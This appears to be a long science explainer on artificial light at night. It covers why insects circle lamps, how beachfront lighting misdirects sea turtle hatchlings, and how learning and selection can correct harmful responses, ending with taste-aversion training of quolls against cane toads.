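| Migrant hawker dragonfly | 20.2° | 29.3° | 0.79 |
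| Yellow underwing moths | 13.9° | 48.0° | 0.82 |
| Lorquin's atlas moth | 8.7° | 30.7° | 0.82 |

Common darters flying in the dark scored only 0.17. But an insect that circles a lamp for any reason has to bank toward it, as a cyclist leans into a bend, so the tilt doesn't prove that light causes it. The method also gives more weight to insects that circle. An insect flying straight past the lamp at 2 metres a second stays within half a metre of it for at most half a second, while one that orbits for five seconds supplies at least ten times as many measurements.

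The stalls and inversions are therefore better evidence for the reflex than the orbits. Turning upside down above a lamp points the insect's back at the light, but doesn't help the insect circle the lamp, reach it or keep it at a fixed compass angle.

### A steering rule with three terms

Fabian and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the reflex was enough to produce these flights. At each moment, the simulated insect turns according to the sum of three corrections,

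*k*₁*θ* + *k*₂*γ* + *k*₃*β*.

*θ* is the angle between the insect's back and the direction of the lamp, *γ* the angle between its back and true vertical, and *β* the angle between its body and its direction of travel. The *θ* term is the dorsal light response. The *γ* term stands for everything else that keeps the insect upright, and the *β* term keeps it facing the way it is going. Each *k* sets how strongly the insect corrects the corresponding error. With *k*₁ at 15 per second, for example, an error of 10 degrees makes the insect turn at 150 degrees per second.

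In the main example, *k*₁ and *k*₃ were 15 and *k*₂ was 1. Without the *β* term, the insect's back comes to rest where 15*θ* = *γ*, fifteen sixteenths of the way from vertical to the lamp, so the lamp almost completely overrides the insect's other means of staying upright. With these settings, the simulated insect orbited, stalled or inverted depending on where it started.

The team then ran 300 five-second simulations with random settings and random starting points up to 5 metres from the lamp in each direction. During the last three seconds, the insects' distance from the lamp changed by a median of −0.06 metres a second, which was not statistically different from zero. Without the *θ* term, the insects moved away at a median of 1.85 metres a second. Some insects may have escaped even with the term, but the lamp held many that would otherwise have left. The steering rule is an example of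 search-free control because it responds to three current errors and never predicts where the insect will end up.

The team also simulated a faulty moon compass by making the insect keep the lamp at the angle where it first appeared. Some of these insects spiralled inward, but they did not consistently fly at right angles to the lamp as real insects did. The paper gives their median change in distance as −1.75 metres a second and states that they escaped. In the other simulations, a negative figure means that the insects got closer, so either the minus sign or the description must be wrong. The spiral formula can't show which, because insects move inward at angles below 90 degrees and outward at angles above 90. The figure can't be used as evidence until someone resolves this conflict, but the difference in flight paths still counts against the compass explanation.

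### Lit sheets and switched lamps

Fabian and colleagues changed the direction of the light to test whether insects were responding to its brightness or trying to stay upright. They first shone a shielded ultraviolet lamp down onto a white sheet on the forest floor. Insects flying over the sheet turned upside down in 42 of 46 videos, and the team saw them tumble and crash. In another setup, the lamp shone up onto a sheet stretched about 2.5 metres above the ground, producing a diffuse glow like the sky's. In 47 of the 55 videos of this setup, no insect orbited, stalled or turned upside down.

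Insects under the overhead sheet passed below the bulb on fairly direct paths and did not fly up to it or gather around it. Their median path length was 1.21 times the distance between start and finish, compared with 3.21 times near a bare lamp. If insects simply flew toward bright things, they should have gathered at the overhead sheet too.

The team repeated the comparison with smaller insects in a clear box 20 centimetres across. Flies, honeybees, caddisflies and other insects flew up steadily when ultraviolet light came from above. When it came from below, all except *Drosophila* fruit flies tipped over soon after take-off and crashed. The flies that crashed over ultraviolet light flew normally over a white LED, so their reflex seems to depend on short wavelengths.

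Switching between two lamps provided a more direct test of the compass hypothesis. Suppose an insect is circling a lamp on its right when that lamp goes out and another comes on to its left. An insect using a compass should turn until the new lamp is on its right. One that keeps its back to the light should roll left and circle in the opposite direction. The team made 70 videos of such switches. The insect went on to orbit the new lamp in 37 of them, and in 25 of those it reversed direction. Insects also reversed in three videos without any switch.

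These reversals are strong evidence against a compass that holds the lamp on one side. The 12 insects that did not reverse are consistent with the reflex, because the new lamp could have appeared on the same side as the old one. However, the sample was less typical of insects at street lamps. Butterflies, which fly by day, appeared in 23 of the 37 videos, while noctuid moths appeared in only 12 and reversed in nine of those. In the other 33 of the 70 videos, the insect did not approach the new lamp, which is hard to explain if lamps strongly attract any insect nearby.

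Sokol (2023) reported in *Why Are Insects Drawn to Light?* that Tyson Hedrick, an expert on insect flight who had previously favoured the navigation hypothesis, called an early version of the study the best argument so far.

### Exceptions and difficulties

The reflex did not trap every insect. Three oleander hawkmoths made more than 60 recorded flights without orbiting or turning over, even when they passed directly above a lamp. Their tilt index was 0.24, slightly higher than that of dragonflies in the dark. *Drosophila* also flew much the same way whether the light was above or below them.

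Yet light traps in the field often catch oleander hawkmoths. Fabian suggested in Scientific American's *Why Insects Are Attracted to Light at Night* that some species may be able to suppress or strengthen the response depending on the circumstances. Or the traps may catch these moths through a different mechanism. Observations of three moths in a tent aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

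Fabian and colleagues say that nobody yet understands why insects don't tilt toward natural lights such as the moon, which is often low enough in the sky that tilting toward it would make an insect turn. They suggest that insects' eyes may adapt separately to bright and dark parts of the view.

Another challenge comes from *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour* (Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko, 2024), a study of 428 wild moths of 64 species. The researchers released each moth about a metre from a lamp that imitated passing headlights, or in the dark as a control. In the dark, 86% flew upward, but after a ten-second pulse of light an average of 37% did. Others flew into the lamp or zigzagged. The zigzagging often began almost at once, without any flight toward the lamp, which the researchers thought might not fit the dorsal light response. They considered temporary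 blindness a possible cause.

However, an insect with this reflex can lose control without first flying toward a lamp. A moth lit from the side should start to roll as soon as it takes off, much as the insects in the box tipped over when the light came from below. Fabusova and colleagues recorded the moths' behaviour by eye and did not measure their tilt, so their results fit either explanation.

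A larger experiment, *Effects of artificial light colour, intensity, structure and contrast on moth flight*, exposed more than 1,200 wild moths to LEDs and tracked over 500 flights in three dimensions. Brighter lamps made more moths fly to the light and made their paths more winding, while brighter surroundings reduced both effects. One lamp produced more winding flight than three lamps with the same total illumination. The reflex would explain these results well, since a lamp should disrupt flight most when it is the only bright thing in view.

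In the same experiment, among the moths that flew, those caught in light traps were more likely to fly toward lamps than those caught with nets. This difference may bias studies that use light-trapped insects. Fabian and colleagues had collected some of the small insects for their box experiment at a light trap, so those insects may have been unusually susceptible to lamps.

Not all moths affected by light end up near a lamp, and some may not fly at all, so a count of insects around a lamp would miss them. In *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths*, Briolat, Galloway and colleagues (2026) studied how LED lighting affects moth activity.

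A lamp's direction affects how much harm it does, but facing it downward may not be enough. Sokol reported that insects seemed least affected under lights that shone straight down. In the published counts, though, nearly every video of a bare bulb facing down showed some abnormal flight, perhaps because insects beside the bulb could still see it. Seymoure, Deitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Glare more than uplight attracts flying insects to artificial lights*, likewise put more weight on glare than on light shining upward. A shield that hides the bulb from the side would reduce glare better than changing the lamp's direction alone.

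### Moths beyond the lamplight

The cameras at Monteverde could not show how the insects reached the lamps. Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, tracked moths over much longer distances by attaching an antenna to each one. According to the University of Würzburg's *Light Pollution Disturbs Moths Even in the Dark* (2024), the antenna weighed 10.5 milligrams and the radar could follow a moth for up to a kilometre. The team tracked 95 moths near Marburg in Germany, releasing them at the centre of a ring of six street lamps, each 85 metres away. Degen (2024) notes in the data description that all the moths were male and that the team released about half of them with the lamps off.

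Only 4% of the moths flew to a lamp, though Degen and colleagues had expected most of them to. Fabian and colleagues, citing an early version of the study, give the count as 2 of 50. Chance would produce a similar share if the lamps caught only passing moths. If moths left the centre in random straight lines and each lamp caught every moth that came within 2 metres, six lamps would catch about 4.5% of them.

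IGB's *Why moths are attracted to light* (2016) reports that street lamps in an earlier field study attracted moths from much farther away, within a radius of about 23 metres. With that radius, the six lamps would have caught about 52% of the moths flying in straight lines. They caught two of 50. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be as high as 14%, but even that would correspond to a radius of only about 6 metres.

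The two studies may differ partly because real moths don't fly in straight lines and some may pass above the lamps. Degen's team also used sodium lamps, which give off mostly yellow and orange light, while the reflex seems to depend on short wavelengths in at least some insects. The radar result is therefore good evidence against strong attraction from 85 metres for these species and lamps, but it doesn't establish a range for lamps in general.

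The lamps still affected moths that never reached them. Hawkmoths and lappet moths flew more winding paths when the lamps were on, including outside the lit area. When the moon was not available as a cue, the lamps also acted as a barrier to lappet moths. Degen said the team did not yet understand how the moon changed the effect. Perhaps moths do navigate by the moon, and lamps disturb them more when they can't see it. If so, a moon compass could matter over long distances even though it doesn't explain why moths circle lamps.

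Skyglow, the faint brightening of the night sky by scattered artificial light, may affect moths' direction in another way. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth*, studied the fall armyworm, a moth that migrates at night. They tethered each moth inside an opaque cylinder so that it could turn freely but see only the sky. On moonless autumn nights in Yunnan, China, 25 moths headed northeast on average, toward the darker part of the sky, although their expected migration route was south.

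The dark part of the sky was always in the same direction during the field test, so that test alone could not show that darkness determined the moths' heading. Ji and colleagues then tested other armyworms indoors under a panel that was bright at one end and dark at the other. The average heading of 34 moths was roughly east-southeast when the dark end was to the east and roughly west when it was to the west. Under an evenly lit panel, 23 moths showed no common direction, and their flight was less stable.

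The reversal indoors is good evidence that the moths used the pattern of brightness to choose a heading. They headed toward darkness, so simple attraction to light can't explain their choice. The experiment doesn't test the dorsal light response, though, because a tethered moth can't bank into a turn. The researchers also didn't follow any free moths under skyglow, so their suggestion that it leads migrants into poor habitat remains untested.

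### Could flying toward light help insects mate?

In the reflex explanation, insects orbit lamps as a side effect of staying upright. Gollo (2026) proposes instead that insects evolved to fly toward light because it helps them find mates. Males and females that fly toward the same natural light may be more likely to meet than those that disperse in all directions. Gollo also suggests that this flight lines up with gradients of pheromones, the scents that many insects use to attract mates.

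Gollo tested the idea in a simulated population containing insects that flew toward light and insects that did not. The simulation varied how much the insects slipped as they turned and how strongly pheromone made them accelerate. With high slip, the light-directed type took over the population in more than 90% of runs. Under other settings, undirected flight did better, and the change between outcomes was abrupt. When Gollo removed the advantage of flying in a particular direction, each type won about half the time, as expected by chance.

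The control run shows that the program had no hidden bias toward one type. But the simulation can't show whether light gives real insects the same advantage, and Gollo says the findings still need to be confirmed in live ones. The idea also doesn't explain why insects turn upside down above a lamp, or why ultraviolet light below them makes them crash.

*Female moths call in vain* (2025) recorded live male privet hawkmoths in a flight tunnel with a female on one side, and linked streetlights to poorer mating prospects. This result doesn't favour Gollo's hypothesis over the reflex explanation, because a male trapped or disoriented for any reason is less likely to reach a female. A better test would use natural light. If Gollo is right, insects on mating flights should head for the moon or the brightest part of the sky more than feeding insects of the same species, and those that do should find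 mates sooner.

### What the insect is controlling

Engineers can find out what a control system regulates by disturbing one quantity at a time and seeing which changes the system corrects. Insects correct the angle between their back and the brightest direction, which on a natural night is a good proxy for staying upright. When the light came from below, they turned over even though this made them crash. Under the overhead sheet, they could have flown up to the light but did not, whereas a moth regulating its distance from the light would have moved closer whenever it could.

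"Attraction to light" therefore describes where insects collect, but it is misleading about how they steer close to a lamp. A crowd can form without attraction, because the number of insects at a lamp is the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long they stay. If five insects happen to pass close to a lamp every minute and each stays for ten minutes, there will be 50 around it. A turtle hatchling, by contrast, crawls to a lamp because it heads in the brightest direction.

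The case also fits some definitions of an evolutionary trap better than others. *Like a moth to a flame* (Kimbrough, 2024) reports that Gareth Jones, a biologist not involved in the research, described the reflex as generally adaptive but maladaptive near strong lights such as lamps. This matches the definition by Schlaepfer and colleagues, in which a formerly reliable cue now leads to harm. Robertson and Blumstein's definition fits less well because it requires a preference, and an insect caught in orbit around a lamp may not prefer the lamp to anywhere else.

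It is less clear what moths are controlling at longer distances. Fabian and colleagues suggest that lamps may trap only insects that happen to pass nearby, but also note that a distant lamp can still be brighter than the night sky, so the reflex might steer insects toward it. The radar followed moths for hundreds of metres without measuring their tilt, while the cameras measured tilt only within a metre or two of the lamp. Tracking moths at the distances in between could show which suggestion is right. If a lamp catches only moths that pass within 2 metres, it should catch about 6% of those that set off in random straight lines from 10 metres away and 1.6% of those from 40 metres. A much higher share would mean the lamp was drawing moths in.

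## Turtle hatchlings and beachfront lighting

Lamps draw turtle hatchlings from across a beach, whereas they hold moths that fly close to them. In 1907 and 1908 the Yale researcher Davenport Hooker shone a lantern at night into a pen of 50 to 75 young loggerheads in Florida's Dry Tortugas, and all of them crawled to the lit area and stayed there. *All the Light They Can and Should Not See* (Ankersen and Gallagher, 2024) traces the research from Hooker's experiments to the first warnings from Florida's growing resorts. In 1963 Robert McFarlane described a nest in Fort Lauderdale, about 9 metres from the surf and 30 metres from a lit coastal highway, where 95% of the hatchlings failed to find the sea.

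### Which cue leads to the sea

Hatchlings usually emerge at night and set off for the water within seconds. They are so low to the ground that seaweed, shells and small bumps in the sand often hide the sea, so they need another cue to its direction. *Orientation and Open-Sea Navigation in Sea Turtles* (Lohmann and Lohmann, 1996) describes two early results. Hatchlings moved from the east coast of Central America to the west coast still crawled seaward, so they do not inherit a compass direction. Covering hatchlings' eyes prevented them from finding the water, which shows that they need sight to do so.

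Mrosovsky and Shettleworth found that hatchlings preferred brighter lights to dimmer ones, and in 1968 they proposed that hatchlings crawl toward the brightest horizon, usually the one over the sea. Partially blindfolded hatchlings made odd turning movements, which is consistent with the idea that hatchlings normally turn until the light reaching both eyes is balanced.

A hatchling heads for the middle of the broadest stretch of light near the horizon, rather than for the brightest single point. *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches* (Witherington, Martin and Trindell, 2014) describes experiments that arranged lights so that a detector with a narrow view and one with a wide view would pick different directions as brightest. Hatchlings went in the direction that a detector with a view about 180 degrees wide would pick. Vertically, they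 used a much thinner band, which was only a few degrees high in green turtles and olive ridleys and ran from 10 degrees below the horizon to 30 degrees above it in loggerheads.

In 1992, Salmon and colleagues tested whether loggerhead hatchlings respond more strongly to the brightness of the horizon or to its height. They put hatchlings in a circular arena with a low, dim horizon on one side and a higher, brighter one on the other, and the hatchlings consistently chose the low, dim side. On most nesting beaches, the sand slopes down to the water, while dunes and plants raise the landward horizon, so the lower horizon is normally toward the sea.

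Blair Witherington tested how hatchlings weigh brightness against shape by giving them a view with black and white stripes on one side and uniform light on the other. Hatchlings moved away from the stripes even when the striped side was twice as bright. At three times the brightness they had no common direction, and at five times most of them went toward the stripes. Avoiding stripes could help hatchlings reach the sea on a natural beach, where plants make the landward view patchy and the sea looks plain. But the ratios apply only to those stripes. Brightness and shape have no common unit, so the experiment cannot show which is more important in general.

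Limpus and Kamrowski (2013), in *Ocean-finding in marine turtles*, propose an order of priority among cues instead of a trade-off. Hatchlings move toward the lowest horizon and, while staying close to that direction, away from high silhouettes. They choose the brightest of the lowest horizons only when the direction of the lowest horizon is ambiguous. On this account, a lamp makes the low horizon impossible to see rather than outweighing it, and the hatchling goes to the lamp as the only "horizon" left.

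In *Influence of horizon elevation on the sea-finding behaviour of hatchling flatback turtles*, Pendoley and Kamrowski (2015) report a field test on Barrow Island, Western Australia. They placed three kinds of lamp, each at three intensities, either in a low creek bed, where the glow appeared at 2 degrees, or behind a high dune, whose dark outline reached 16 degrees. At medium and high intensity, hatchlings kept to the seaward direction significantly better when the light was behind the dune, with all three kinds of lamp. At low intensity, the difference remained for metal halide lamps but not for high-pressure sodium or fluorescent ones.

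These results show that a dune protects hatchlings, but either account could explain why. The dune gave the landward side a high silhouette, which hatchlings avoid. It also raised the glow, and if flatbacks detect light in a band as thin as green turtles do, light at 16 degrees would hardly add to the brightness they perceive. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to raise the light without raising a dark outline in front of it.

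### Why hatchlings do not follow the moon

Researchers tested how hatchlings at sea responded to a lamp after the moon had set, and their paper does not claim that the hatchlings mistook the lamp for the moon. A University of Western Australia press release about the study, *Scientists measure impact of artificial light on sea turtles* (2016), nevertheless reported that they swam to the lamp "thinking it was the moon". This matches a popular account in which hatchlings reach the sea by following the moon and go to lamps because they mistake them for it.

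A hatchling that followed the moon would often go inland. On an east-facing beach, for example, the moon sets over the land. Witherington released loggerhead hatchlings inside transparent cylinders on such a beach at moonset. Those with a clear view headed for the sea, away from the moon. When he covered the cylinders with wax paper, which lets light through but blurs shapes, the hatchlings inside headed roughly toward the moon. In an earlier test, loggerheads wearing wax-paper goggles still went seaward. Brightness alone can therefore guide hatchlings to the sea, but they need to see shapes when the sea is not the brightest direction.

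The moon does affect hatchlings, but as part of the light around them. Witherington (2022), in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?*, explains that a high moon is above the band of sky that matters most to them, and that its light also brightens every other direction. Moonlight is as strong over the water as on the beach, but a lamp's light fades quickly with distance. A lamp that shines toward the beach with an intensity of 1,000 candelas gives a hatchling 50 metres away 1,000/50² = 0.4 lux, slightly more than a full moon. Over the water 5 kilometres away, the same lamp gives only 0.00004 lux.

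Moonlight makes a lamp stand out less by lighting the rest of the scene, so lamps do more harm on dark nights. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moon was on average 40% lit on nights when hatchlings from a Florida nest became disoriented and 60% lit on nights when they did not. Phase is only a rough measure of moonlight, since even a full moon can be behind clouds or below the horizon when a nest hatches.

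Witherington and colleagues call the lamp a supernormal stimulus because its brightness overrides the other cues. The term fits the hatchlings' choice of direction better than the strength of their response, because lamps mainly change where hatchlings crawl and have little effect on how soon or how vigorously they do so.

### From the beach to the open sea

The light on the beach is the first of three cues that take a hatchling offshore. Once in the water, the hatchling swims into the waves. In shallow water, waves bend until they approach the beach head-on, so swimming into them leads away from land. Lohmann and Lohmann released green turtles on days when waves came from unusual directions, and the hatchlings swam into the waves even when that took them back toward shore. On days without waves, tethered loggerheads swam in circles or in seemingly random directions.

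Hatchlings can also sense the direction of waves in the dark, by feeling how the water moves them. A turtle facing the waves goes up, back, down and forward with each one, but a turtle travelling with them goes up, forward, down and back. Lohmann and Lohmann's team built a machine that moved hatchlings through these circles in the air, where they make swimming movements because nothing touches their undersides. When the motion imitated waves from the right or left, the hatchlings tried to turn towards that side.

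Farther out, waves no longer reliably point away from land, and hatchlings probably switch to a magnetic compass, which they have to set first. In one experiment, hatchlings that had swum toward a light in the east later swam roughly east in complete darkness, and those that had seen a light in the west swam roughly west. Reversing the magnetic field reversed their direction. Hatchlings that had seen no light had no common heading. Crawling along a 4.1-metre runway toward a light was enough to set the compass, as was swimming into waves for a time.

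The arrangement works well on a dark beach, because the first two cues agree and either can set the heading for the third. On a lit beach, a hatchling can carry a wrong heading into the sea. In another experiment, loggerhead hatchlings crawled landward toward a light for two minutes before they entered the sea from a dark beach. They swam offshore normally if there were waves but not if the sea was calm, although hatchlings that had crawled seaward were well oriented in calm water. Waves evidently correct a short mistake on land, since hatchlings can head offshore by swimming into them. A wrongly set compass would explain the failure in calm water, but hatchlings whose compass had not been set at all might fail too.

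Hatchlings that had crawled toward a landward light for two hours were also worse at crawling to the sea afterward. FWC advises people who find stray hatchlings to take them to a dark part of the beach and let them walk into the surf, and to put any that do not crawl vigorously in the water. But a hatchling that has spent hours heading for a lamp may crawl vigorously in the wrong direction, so rescuers need to watch it until it swims off.

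Lamps can also attract hatchlings that have already reached the water. In *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* (2016), Thums, Whiting and colleagues glued acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings at Ningaloo Reef in Western Australia and released them into a grid of 36 underwater receivers. Half had only natural light and the faint glow of a town, and half had a 400-watt metal halide lamp on a moored boat. Of the 16 usable tracks with the lamp on, 14 led to it. Hatchlings spent an average of 19.5 minutes in the grid with the lamp and 15.8 minutes without it. They swam at about the same speed in both cases, so the lamp seems to have delayed them by changing their route.

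The second night gives better evidence because on the first, wind pushed the boat northwest of the release point, close to the direction hatchlings took without a lamp. On the second night the lamp was slightly east of north, and all six tracked hatchlings went that way. Currents also carried the animals, and the receivers recorded where they went but not which way they faced. Even so, the result limits Lohmann and Lohmann's conclusion that hatchlings in the water appear to ignore visual cues. That conclusion may hold for natural light but not for a strong lamp nearby.

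The lamp held the hatchlings only temporarily, and most left the grid soon afterwards. One swam to the lamp, returned to shore and then set out again. Predatory fish are most dangerous close to land, so some hatchlings could still be eaten if they spend a few extra minutes there, but Thums and colleagues did not measure deaths. One transmitter stayed in the grid for 28 hours, and they suspect it was inside a predator.

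### Counting the hatchlings that go astray

Reports from beaches use "disorientation" for two mistakes. Researchers distinguish misorientation, a fairly straight crawl in the wrong direction, from disorientation, a crawl with no steady direction. Misoriented hatchlings often become disoriented when they reach a lamp. Witherington and colleagues describe how they can also get stuck at the edge of a shadow. A hatchling leaves the shadow for the bright sand, sees the lamp, heads back toward it through the shadow, and may repeat this until it is exhausted.

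*Record number of 'disoriented' turtles hatch in 2025 says Mote* (Longboat Key News, 2025) reports that Mote Marine Laboratory recorded 716 disorientation events on Sarasota County's beaches in 2025, the laboratory's highest total ever. The count does not support the headline's "record number" of turtles, because an event can involve many hatchlings or a nesting female returning to the sea. Nests also rose, from 4,369 in 2024 to a record 5,735, so events would probably have risen somewhat even if the risk at each nest had stayed the same. Dividing 716 by 5,735 would not give the risk per nest, because some nests never hatch and some events don't involve hatchlings. Brisk (2026), in *Sarasota County follows a record sea turtle nesting season*, reported that Sarasota had another good season in 2026 and that experts again wanted residents to do more to prevent disorientation.

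Just to the north, volunteers on Anna Maria Island published separate figures for nests, hatchlings and deaths, which appeared in Anna Maria Island Sun's *Turtle Watch reports fatal hatchling disorientations* (2026). Here they are beside the Pinellas County study:

| Place and period | Unit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Maria Island, 2026 season to 14 August | Hatched nests with disorientation | 54 of 148 |
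| | Disoriented hatchlings | 1,534–3,550 of 8,722 |
| | Disoriented hatchlings found dead | 143 |
| | Disoriented adults | 20 |
| Pinellas County, 2018–2023 | Nests with at least five disoriented hatchlings | 377 of 1,048 that hatched |

Partway through the nesting season, Anna Maria Island had 457 loggerhead nests, fewer than a third of which had hatched. Of the hatched nests, 36% had disoriented hatchlings, and somewhere between 18% and 41% of hatchlings went astray. That range is wide because observers work from tracks, which overlap and wash away. The share of nests affected over the whole season could be quite different from 36%. The rate for 2025 was 31%.

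Most hatchlings that go astray are not found dead, so a count of bodies gives only a minimum for the number that die. Crabs and birds eat many of them, and others dry out unseen among the dune plants. The 143 bodies found on Anna Maria Island, 55 of them on one road on one night, were between 4% and 9% of the disoriented hatchlings. At Melbourne Beach, Florida, people once found hundreds of dead loggerheads beneath a single lamp, to the complete surprise of the property's caretaker.

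The number of disoriented hatchlings, on the other hand, overstates the number of deaths. In Pinellas County, 39% of disoriented hatchlings reached the water, and McNally and colleagues think the true share was higher because people and tides erase tracks. They presume most of the rest died, but some of those would have died on a dark beach too. In one study on Onslow Beach in North Carolina, ghost crabs took 24% of the loggerhead hatchlings.

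These distinctions matter for the best-known statistic in the field, that lamps affect 100,000 Florida hatchlings a year, because sources differ on what it counts. Sea Turtle Conservancy's *Artificial Lighting* gives it as the number *disoriented*, and its sources include the state's database of disorientation reports. The same group's *Beachfront Lighting* applies "over 100,000" to adults and hatchlings together. In National Fish and Wildlife Foundation's *Keeping Sea Turtles in the Dark* (2019), the group's director, David Godfrey, included deaths, saying that the exact number that are "disoriented and die" each year was unknown but "probably well over 100,000". National Wildlife Federation's *Hope for Sea Turtles Amid Wildlife-friendly Lighting Ordinances* (2025) repeats his quotation word for word, so it is not a new estimate. Other figures for deaths are lower, with FWC putting them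 in the thousands and Scientific American's *Oil Spill Fines Pay For Turtle-Saving LED Lights* in the tens of thousands.

A rough calculation suggests that 100,000 is a reasonable figure for disoriented hatchlings. Florida had 98,601 loggerhead nests in 2012, and McNally and colleagues cite a statewide disorientation rate of 3% of nests for 2018, which would be about 3,000 nests. Hatched nests on Anna Maria Island produced about 59 hatchlings each, and in Pinellas County an average of 54% of the hatchlings from an affected nest became disoriented. Together, these figures give about 94,000 disoriented hatchlings. They come from different years and beaches, and the total would be lower if the 3% applies only to nests that hatch. If 39% of the 94,000 reached the water, as in Pinellas County, about 57,000 would not. For deaths to total "well over 100,000", the disorientation rate or the number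 of deaths at sea would have to be much higher.

When hatchlings crawl to a lamp and die there, their behavior meets the usual criteria for an evolutionary trap, but no one knows how much these deaths reduce turtle populations. The review *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* points out that turtles can take decades to mature, which makes the long-term effect of the deaths hard to measure.

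### What turtle-safe lamps change

Florida advises that beachfront lights be low, shielded and long in wavelength. Low, shielded lamps put less light into the band near the horizon that hatchlings use to orient, and hiding the bulb from the beach keeps one direction from looking far brighter than the rest. Long-wavelength light reaches the same places but attracts hatchlings less. The state recommends wavelengths of at least 560 nanometres, which look amber, orange or red.

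Turtles see red light poorly. In recordings of electrical activity from green turtles' eyes, red light had to be about 100 times as intense as blue to produce a similar response. In choice experiments, it had to be about 600 times as intense before hatchlings were equally attracted to it. The experiments used different lights, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that hatchlings also give less weight to long wavelengths that they can see. Loggerheads in Florida even avoided fairly bright yellow light, though Australian loggerheads did not.

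People cannot judge a lamp's wavelengths by its colour. A mixture of green light at 525 nanometres and red at 645 looks yellow to us, much like pure yellow at 588. The pure yellow would attract hatchlings only weakly, while the green in the mixture would attract them strongly. Buyers therefore need to know a yellow bulb's spectrum to tell how strongly it will attract hatchlings.

Even a true amber lamp can draw hatchlings in the wrong direction, particularly on moonless nights. Kristen Mazzarella, who directs the Anna Maria Island volunteers, told the Anna Maria Island Sun that shielding is as important as colour, because a wall lit by an amber lamp looks like the night sky. The lit wall can be broad and low, like the horizon a hatchling looks for. Indoor light matters too, and Escambia County, Florida, requires windows that let through no more than 45% of the light.

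The evidence that lighting rules work is encouraging but limited. Brevard County passed a lighting ordinance in 1985, and Witherington found that hatchlings became disoriented less often after the county began enforcing it. However, weather, moonlight or the location of nests could also have changed over that time. In Pinellas County, where few owners have adopted turtle-friendly lamps, the share of nests with disorientation rose from 26% in 2018 to 50% in 2023. McNally and colleagues could not directly link the rise to lamps because they had no measurements of the light at each nest. They also found disoriented hatchlings at 5 of 23 nests with barriers, but that sample is too small to judge whether barriers help.

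The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Evaluating Orientation Response of Sea Turtle Hatchlings to Physical Cues* describes replacing or altering lamps as effective against the worst lights, but notes that safety lighting and ambient glow remain. This glow may affect hatchlings even away from cities. In *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles*, Wooley, Keiner and colleagues (2024) filmed hatchlings from 21 nests in South Carolina and found that they crawled faster in moonlight and more slowly under both low and high levels of light pollution.

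Dunes can help with the light that remains by blocking some of it and restoring the dark landward outline. In Pinellas County, an average of 29% of nests on the upper beach had disoriented hatchlings each year, compared with 49% in the middle. Nests near the dunes were better protected even though they were closer to the buildings. Limpus and Kamrowski recommend reducing light and reshaping beaches so that the lowest horizon is toward the sea. FWC advises against using brighter lamps at sea to draw hatchlings across the sand, because the lamps could keep them from dispersing and expose them to more fish. The turtles that swam to the boat at Ningaloo support that concern.

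## How learning and natural selection correct a harmful response

Shielding a lamp makes a beach safer but leaves the hatchlings' response to light unchanged. The response can also change, either because an individual learns from a mistake or because animals that respond differently leave more offspring. *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (2005) discusses both as ways for native species to adjust to invaders. An animal must survive a mistake to learn from it, while selection can act even when the mistake is fatal, but only if some animals with a different inherited response survive.

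### What learning requires

*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* divides learning into four steps: an animal perceives a cue, responds to it, experiences an outcome and adjusts its behaviour. A trap can interrupt the process at any step. In muddy water, for example, fathead minnows can't see a new predator well enough to learn about it. An animal that dies from its mistake, or makes that choice only once in its life, has no later choice to adjust.

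A gull chick that pecks at the wrong object gets no food and can try another a moment later. A turtle hatchling that follows a lamp onto a road and dies cannot try again, and its siblings cannot learn from its death because they are making their own crawl at about the same time. Even a hatchling that someone rescues from the road will never again have to find the sea from a nest.

To learn from a harmful choice, an animal must also find out the result soon enough to connect it with the choice. A frog that leaves after laying her eggs will not find out if the pond dries up and her tadpoles die. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* describes a similar problem in *Anthocharis midea*, a North American butterfly. Females lay eggs on the introduced plant, sometimes in preference to other plants, but the caterpillars cannot survive on it. The caterpillars avoid eating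 it when they have a choice, so they can detect a difference between the plants, but that difference does not stop their mothers from laying eggs on it.

Even prompt feedback may not make it clear that an option has become bad. If a feeding site has always had food, one empty visit is a strong sign of change. But if it had food on only half of visits, at random, five visits in a row would all be empty about 3% of the time (0.5⁵) even if nothing had changed. Animals used to variable rewards may therefore keep returning to a site that no longer has food. An animal that wrongly avoids a good site gets no feedback about it, so conservationists sometimes broadcast attractive cues there to bring animals in.

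Learning can also create a trap, because animals learn from rewards they can detect. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to catch but poor food for their chicks. Because the adult gets a meal at once and the chick is harmed only later, the adult would have to learn to avoid something that still seems rewarding.

### Training quolls to avoid toads

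Cane toads have spread across northern Australia since their introduction to Queensland in 1935. Their toxins are very different from those of native frogs, and a single large toad can kill a northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial predator. Because a mistake can be fatal, the acceptance threshold for toads is close to 1. But a quoll that attacks a large toad usually dies, so it has no chance to learn to avoid them.

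O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010), in *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, tested a way for quolls to learn to avoid toads without dying. They gave each of 31 captive-reared young quolls a dead toad weighing less than 2 grams, too small to kill a quoll, with a nausea-inducing drug added. Another 31 quolls received no bait. Many animals avoid a food after a single meal of it makes them ill, which is called conditioned taste aversion. When the team later showed some of the quolls a small live toad, four untrained males attacked it through mesh. One trained male bit a toad and let it go unharmed, and no females attacked.

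The team then fitted all 62 quolls with radio collars and released them at five sites where toads lived:

| Group | Found dead | Known toad deaths | Estimated daily survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained females | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Untrained females | 4 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Trained males | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Untrained males | 5 | 5 | 0.58 |

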